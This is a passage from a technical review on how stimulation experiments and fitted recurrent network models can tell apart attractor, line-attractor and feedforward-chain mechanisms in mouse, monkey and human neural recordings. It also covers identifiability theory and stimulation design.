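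*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, by Ulises Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues, found the same combination in RNNs fitted to recordings of 7,884 ALM neurons, with separate networks for the two hemispheres. The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and licked left or right. Three of the main model's ten dimensions are coding dimensions for the stimulus, the choice and the response, which together explain about 20% of the variance in activity. The other seven are residual dimensions, along which activity differs little between left and right trials.

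The researchers pushed the fitted networks for 100 milliseconds at different times during the delay. Pushes along the choice dimension mostly decayed, although later ones had more effect. Pushes along a few residual dimensions reliably reversed the choice, even though each dimension accounts for only 1–4% of the variance.

Since no current method can push neural activity in a living brain along an arbitrary dimension, they also simulated stimulation of small groups of neurons. Perturbing the 20 to 30 neurons most strongly aligned with an influential residual dimension removed or reversed the choice signal. These neurons fired about 4 spikes per second during the delay, and their rates differed by only 0.3 spikes per second between right and left trials. The neurons most aligned with the choice dimension fired about 14 spikes per second, and their rates differed by 15 between the two trial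 types. Perturbing these neurons weakened the choice signal only while the input lasted.

When the researchers withheld the cue to respond, the fitted networks settled at one of two stable fixed points. In mouse trials with a delay of 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2, activity along the choice dimension had already stabilised by 1.2 seconds. This counts against a chain that runs out at the usual response time. Therefore, in the combined account, a chain amplifies weak signals and delivers them to a pair of attractors.

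That account relies heavily on the fitted networks. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues made these pushes only in simulations, not in mice. They fitted the main models to trial averages, which constrain the flow field poorly away from the usual path. The results held for different random starts and numbers of dimensions, but all the networks came from the same fitting procedure. Two experiments provide independent support, the photostimulation by Daie and colleagues for the amplifying chain and the 2019 experiment for the two end points.

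A longer delay helps separate explanations that make the same predictions under normal conditions. Qian and Pehlevan fitted networks to one signal from the same recordings and found that the networks maintained a choice through a longer delay only if they were trained with added noise. Perturbing the state during unusually long delays would show whether it is at an attractor or still moving along a chain.

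### A line attractor in the hypothalamus

Models fitted to recordings first suggested a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, but such models can mistake a feedforward chain for one. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, by Amit Vinograd and colleagues, describes a more direct test. The researchers imaged neurons in the hypothalamus while mice with their heads held still watched other mice fight. They identified the neurons that contributed to the supposed line attractor and stimulated chosen groups of neurons with patterned light.

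Activity persisted after each pulse to those neurons, so repeated pulses moved the state further along the line in steps. When pushed off the line, the state quickly returned to it. With a single point attractor, the state would have returned to the same point after each pulse, and with a pair of attractors it would have settled at one end. Stimulating single cells also revealed connections among the neurons that contribute to the line, which supports a network explanation over one based on isolated cells.

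*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) tested a similar proposal in freely moving female mice. The researchers briefly silenced the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus while imaging neurons there. The silencing pushed activity off the line attractor at several positions along it, and each time the activity then returned to the nearest fixed point.

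In the same study, the researchers also tested their model on the perturbed trials. They fitted it without the data recorded during each stimulation and for 20 seconds afterwards, then used it to predict the state's path back. The predictions succeeded, so the model's flow field was informative about states left out of the fit.

Returning to the line is weaker evidence of memory than staying at a new position on it. A leaky population driven by a steady sensory input also returns to its previous level after being silenced, and a different input would give it a different level. The experiments in male mice that pushed activity along the line are therefore more informative about memory.

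Those pushes still leave some alternatives. A row of closely spaced point attractors would look like a line attractor unless the pushes were very small. A feedforward chain can also add up pulses and hold the result for a time. With a leak time constant of 10 milliseconds, the chain would need about 1,000 links to hold a signal for 10 seconds, which seems implausible. With slow chemical signals that last one second, it would need only about ten. Pushing neurons at different supposed stages and comparing how long the effects last would test for such a chain.

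### What interventions can identify

These experiments test a few mechanisms chosen in advance. A more general approach is to fit a model to the perturbed activity and prove that no other model of the same kind fits equally well. Amin Nejatbakhsh and Yixin Wang did this in 2025 for systems with linear dynamics. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, extended the result to nonlinear dynamics, which can have several attractors. Their model is

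$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \bar{y}_t = f(x_t).$$

The state $x$ contains a few latent variables, $g$ is the rule for their next values, and $u$ is the stimulation, which reaches them through the matrix $B$. The function $f$ gives the noise-free activity $\bar{y}$ of the recorded neurons. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $m_t$ has a 0 for each latent variable that the stimulation reaches and a 1 for each of the others. The zeros express the crucial assumption that when stimulation reaches a latent variable, the variable's next value depends only on the stimulation and noise, not on $g$.

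Without interventions, unlimited data determine the latent variables up to an affine map. If two models produce the same distribution of noise-free activity, their latent variables satisfy

$$\hat{x}_t = M x_t + c$$

for some invertible matrix $M$ and constant vector $c$. Fitted variables can therefore be mixtures of the true ones.

Interventions remove the mixing. Suppose there are two latent variables and the stimulation reaches only the first. The first fitted variable is

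$$\hat{x}_1 = M_{11}x_1 + M_{12}x_2 + c_1.$$

During the stimulation, $\hat{x}_1$ must not depend on the past, but $x_2$ still does, so $M_{12}$ must be zero. The second fitted variable, $\hat{x}_2$, must keep following its usual rule while $x_1$ has stopped following its own, so $M_{21}$ must also be zero. Only the order, scale and shift of the two variables remain free.

With more variables, the same result holds if, for every pair, some intervention pattern reaches exactly one of the two. This means that each variable must be reached by a different set of patterns. Four patterns have $2^4=16$ subsets, so four suitable patterns could in principle separate 12 variables.

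### The assumptions behind the theorem

Several conditions have to hold besides the severed link to the past:

- **No hidden latent variables.** Different latent states must produce different noise-free activity. The circuit of two neurons with only one recorded fails this condition, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of unrecorded neurons.
- **Simple noise.** The random changes in the latent variables must be Gaussian, with the same covariance at every step and no memory of earlier steps. Slowly varying input from another brain area violates this.
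- **Full coverage.** The state must be able to reach every part of latent space, both with and without interventions.
- **Independent stimulation.** The experimenter must know the stimulation, and it must not depend on the current state. A device that stimulates whenever activity enters a certain region breaks this condition.

The functions $f$ and $g$ must also have continuous derivatives, $f$ must have a smooth inverse on the activity it produces, and the Jacobian of $g$ must be invertible in at least one state.

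The condition that the link be severed is hard to meet with real stimulation, because a weak current adds to a neuron's usual input without removing it. If stimulation only adds $Bu_t$ to $g(x_t)$, any mixture $\hat{x}=Mx$ has an equally valid description with the input matrix $MB$, so the argument above no longer applies. Tolle and colleagues suggest that optogenetic silencing or the dynamic clamp, which controls a cell's electrical input in real time, could come close to the required intervention. In simulations, their method tolerated some departure from the assumption of a severed link. The theorem also concerns latent variables rather than neurons, and silencing a few neurons may not cut off a variable that depends on thousands.

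The affine result helps identify mechanisms because an invertible affine map preserves the number of attractors and the eigenvalues at every fixed point. If the assumptions hold, unlimited data without interventions would therefore be enough to distinguish a line attractor from a pair of attractors. Experimenters would still need interventions to learn which variables each stimulation reaches and to measure non-normal amplification, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

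Interventions also help by pushing the state into regions it would otherwise rarely visit. In a two-attractor system studied by Tolle and colleagues, a nonlinear model trained without interventions misses the transitions between the attractors. They attribute this to the ambiguity in coordinates that interventions remove, but mixed coordinates can't make a transition disappear. More likely, the training data contained too few transitions, and they note themselves that identification holds only where the training trajectories go.

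### Three simulated decision circuits

Tolle and colleagues tested the approach on three explanations of decision-making: a point attractor driven by input, a line attractor that adds up evidence, and a pair of attractors. The last of these was

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.6x_1^3 + 2x_1 + 0.1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + 0.1.$$

It has attractors at $x_1\approx1.85$ and $x_1\approx-1.80$, with a boundary between them at about $-0.05$. For each system, they simulated 40 trials of 20 seconds, recording ten signals and intervening at random times through two input channels, which gave about 600 interventions for training.

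A linear model recovered the point attractor and the line attractor. For the third system, it merged the two attractors into one fixed point because a linear system cannot have two isolated fixed points. A nonlinear model recovered all three flow fields.

The simulated interventions satisfied the theorem's main assumption exactly, and the model had access to the whole circuit's activity. The comparison also left out the feedforward chain, the mechanism most easily mistaken for a line attractor. The nonlinear model would also need to distinguish these two mechanisms, preferably with only some of the neurons recorded.

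Rollout accuracy tracked the correctness of the latent dynamics much better than reconstruction accuracy did. In a rollout, the model receives only the starting state and the stimulation, and has to predict everything that follows. Reconstruction accuracy measures how well a model reproduces activity it has already received, and it stayed near its maximum even when the latent dynamics were wrong.

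### Stimulation in a monkey and a patient

The team then fitted the models to recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex. The data came from 14 sessions with 96 electrodes and included 686 trials without stimulation and 685 with stimulation at one of 12 sites. The nonlinear model reconstructed both kinds of trial better than the linear one. In rollouts, its advantage was largest on stimulated trials, which suggests that nonlinear effects matter most when stimulation pushes activity off its usual path.

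The human data came from one person with epilepsy, who received single electrical pulses at 50 sites while electrodes inside the skull recorded 99 channels. The researchers kept all ten trials from one site out of training. On those trials, the correlation between rollout predictions and actual activity was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one.

The withheld site was only 3.5 millimetres from a site used in training, and the theorem gives no guarantee for unseen sites. Tolle and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. The true flow field is not known for either dataset, so the better predictions show that the linear model is inadequate but not that the nonlinear model has the right attractors.

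### Choosing where and how to push

Many stimulation experiments repeat the same pulse at regular intervals. This makes noise easier to average out, but every pulse tests a similar displacement. In the two-attractor simulation, Tolle and colleagues compared four protocols with the same number of pulses. Equal pulses at regular times recovered the dynamics worst. Varying the pulse size improved recovery most, and irregular timing also helped.

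The direction of a perturbation also matters. In *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics*, Müller, Hennig and colleagues (2026) compared methods that choose each stimulation using the responses to earlier ones. They simulated 100 neurons whose slow dynamics occupied three dimensions. They kept the eigenvalues of the weight matrix for those dimensions at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and varied the angles between its eigenvectors to make the system more or less non-normal. After each stimulation, they refitted a linear model and used it to select the next stimulation.

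Two of the methods came from earlier work. The one from Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) spreads stimulation evenly over the directions that produce the most total activity. The one from Ogino and colleagues (2026) is designed to make the evoked activity equally variable in all directions, which means stimulating fast-decaying patterns more often. Müller and colleagues added two methods, Hybrid and Balanced. Hybrid spreads stimulation evenly within the estimated low-dimensional subspace. Balanced stimulates along one of the three main left eigenvectors of the fitted weight matrix, chosen at random.

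The table gives the average number of stimulations that each method needed to estimate the three-dimensional dynamics as accurately as 1,000 random stimulations did:

| Method | Normal system | Mildly non-normal | Strongly non-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | 56 | 93 | 116 |
| Ogino and colleagues | 116 | 199 | 313 |
| Hybrid | 16 | 24 | 42 |
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 19 |

Balanced does well because the left eigenvectors determine how strongly a push excites each mode. In a normal system these vectors are orthogonal, so pushes spread evenly over the subspace excite the modes evenly. In a non-normal system they can point in similar directions, and the same pushes then excite some combinations of modes much more than others. For a line attractor, one left eigenvector is the selection vector, so Balanced repeatedly tests the direction that matters most for memory.

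The best method depends on what the experimenter wants to know. To estimate all the connections among the 100 neurons to a fixed accuracy, Balanced needed about 190 stimulations, while the other three methods needed between 73 and 88. The benchmark is also easier than the same problem in a brain, because its systems are linear, every neuron is recorded, and the experimenter can stimulate any neuron by any amount. The researchers scored the estimates using the true three-dimensional subspace, so the results do not include errors in finding it.

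### Limits of stimulation

**Few controllable directions.** Stimulation acts on neurons or small regions, and the direction of interest may be spread over thousands of neurons. Suppose a coding direction involves 4,000 neurons equally, and an experimenter pushes 30 of them by equal amounts, each in the right direction. The cosine of the angle between the push and the coding direction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{30}{4000}} \approx 0.09.$$

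More than 99% of the perturbation's squared magnitude is orthogonal to the intended direction. If the system is non-normal, this orthogonal part can have the larger effect on the choice. Researchers therefore need to measure the displacement that stimulation causes instead of inferring it from the targeted neurons. It helps if a few neurons account for much of the coding direction.

Perturbations in some directions also have little effect on the task. In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea and Duncker perturbed monkey motor cortex and found that the dynamics of reaching were sensitive to perturbations only within a low-dimensional subspace. Randomly chosen stimulation may therefore reveal little about the task's mechanism, although a lack of effect does show that the circuit resists disturbances in the stimulated directions.

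A strong pulse can drive neurons to firing rates that never occur in the task, where the flow field may be different. Silencing many neurons also removes the feedback they normally provide, so activity during silencing does not reveal the dynamics of the intact circuit. Activity after the perturbation ends is more informative. One check is to repeat the experiment with a push half as large, because near a fixed point the response should also be about half as large. If it is not, the push may have driven the network to firing rates that do not occur in the task, or the state may have come close to a boundary between attractors.

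Electrical stimulation also corrupts the signal on the stimulated channels. In the human data, Tolle and colleagues interpolated and masked those channels, which removed some of the most direct evidence of what the pulse did.

**Effects through unrecorded areas.** A push to one area can spread to others and come back. ALM and the motor thalamus form a loop, and silencing the thalamus almost completely abolishes ALM activity. The two end points in ALM may therefore be attractors of the whole loop. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues also fitted a network of both areas, with no recurrent connections within the thalamus. As in ALM, simulated pushes to the thalamus along its choice dimension had little effect on the decision, while pushes along some residual dimensions disrupted it.

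Timing can help show whether the dynamics arise locally or depend on another area. If a signal needs 20 milliseconds to travel to another area and back, local activity in the first 20 milliseconds after a push depends only on the local circuit and on input that was already on its way. Recording both areas or briefly silencing the second while pushing the first would be more reliable. But if silencing makes local activity collapse, the experiment no longer tests the local circuit in its normal state.

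### Learning as a probe

Training an animal or a network on a new task is another way to change a circuit, and it does not require stimulation. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, propose this under the name "perturbation-by-learning". They study rank-one networks with an input vector $m$, an output vector $z$ and recurrent weights proportional to $uv^{\top}$. In a linear network of this kind, four products determine the output:

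$$z\cdot m, \qquad z\cdot u, \qquad v\cdot m, \qquad v\cdot u.$$

Two networks can agree on all four but differ in other quantities, such as the length of $u$. Ger and Barak constructed such a pair, which gave the same output. Adding noise to the input revealed no difference between them. When the researchers trained both networks on the same new task, their outputs diverged, and only one network's error plateaued.

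The difference arises because gradient descent changes the vectors rather than the four products. One term in the rate of change of $v\cdot u$ is proportional to $|u|^2+|v|^2$. If $|v|^2$ is 1 in both networks, and $|u|^2$ is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, this term is initially 2.5 times as large in the second.

However, the two networks already have the same mechanism in the sense used here. Their activity follows the same two time courses, along $m$ and along $u$, and obeys the same equations. Learning reveals a difference in their weights that affects how they will change. Recording every neuron might reveal this difference without training, because the overall size of the activity depends on the length of $u$.

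Using this probe on an animal would require a good model of how its synapses change. Ger and Barak assume gradient descent on the four vectors, but the brain's learning rule is unknown, and many RNN studies train the full weight matrix. An animal's history could also affect the result. In simulations, Ger and Barak trained nonlinear networks on one of two tasks and then trained all of them on a third. The networks' final outputs matched, but quantities that did not affect those outputs still differed depending on which task each network had learned first.
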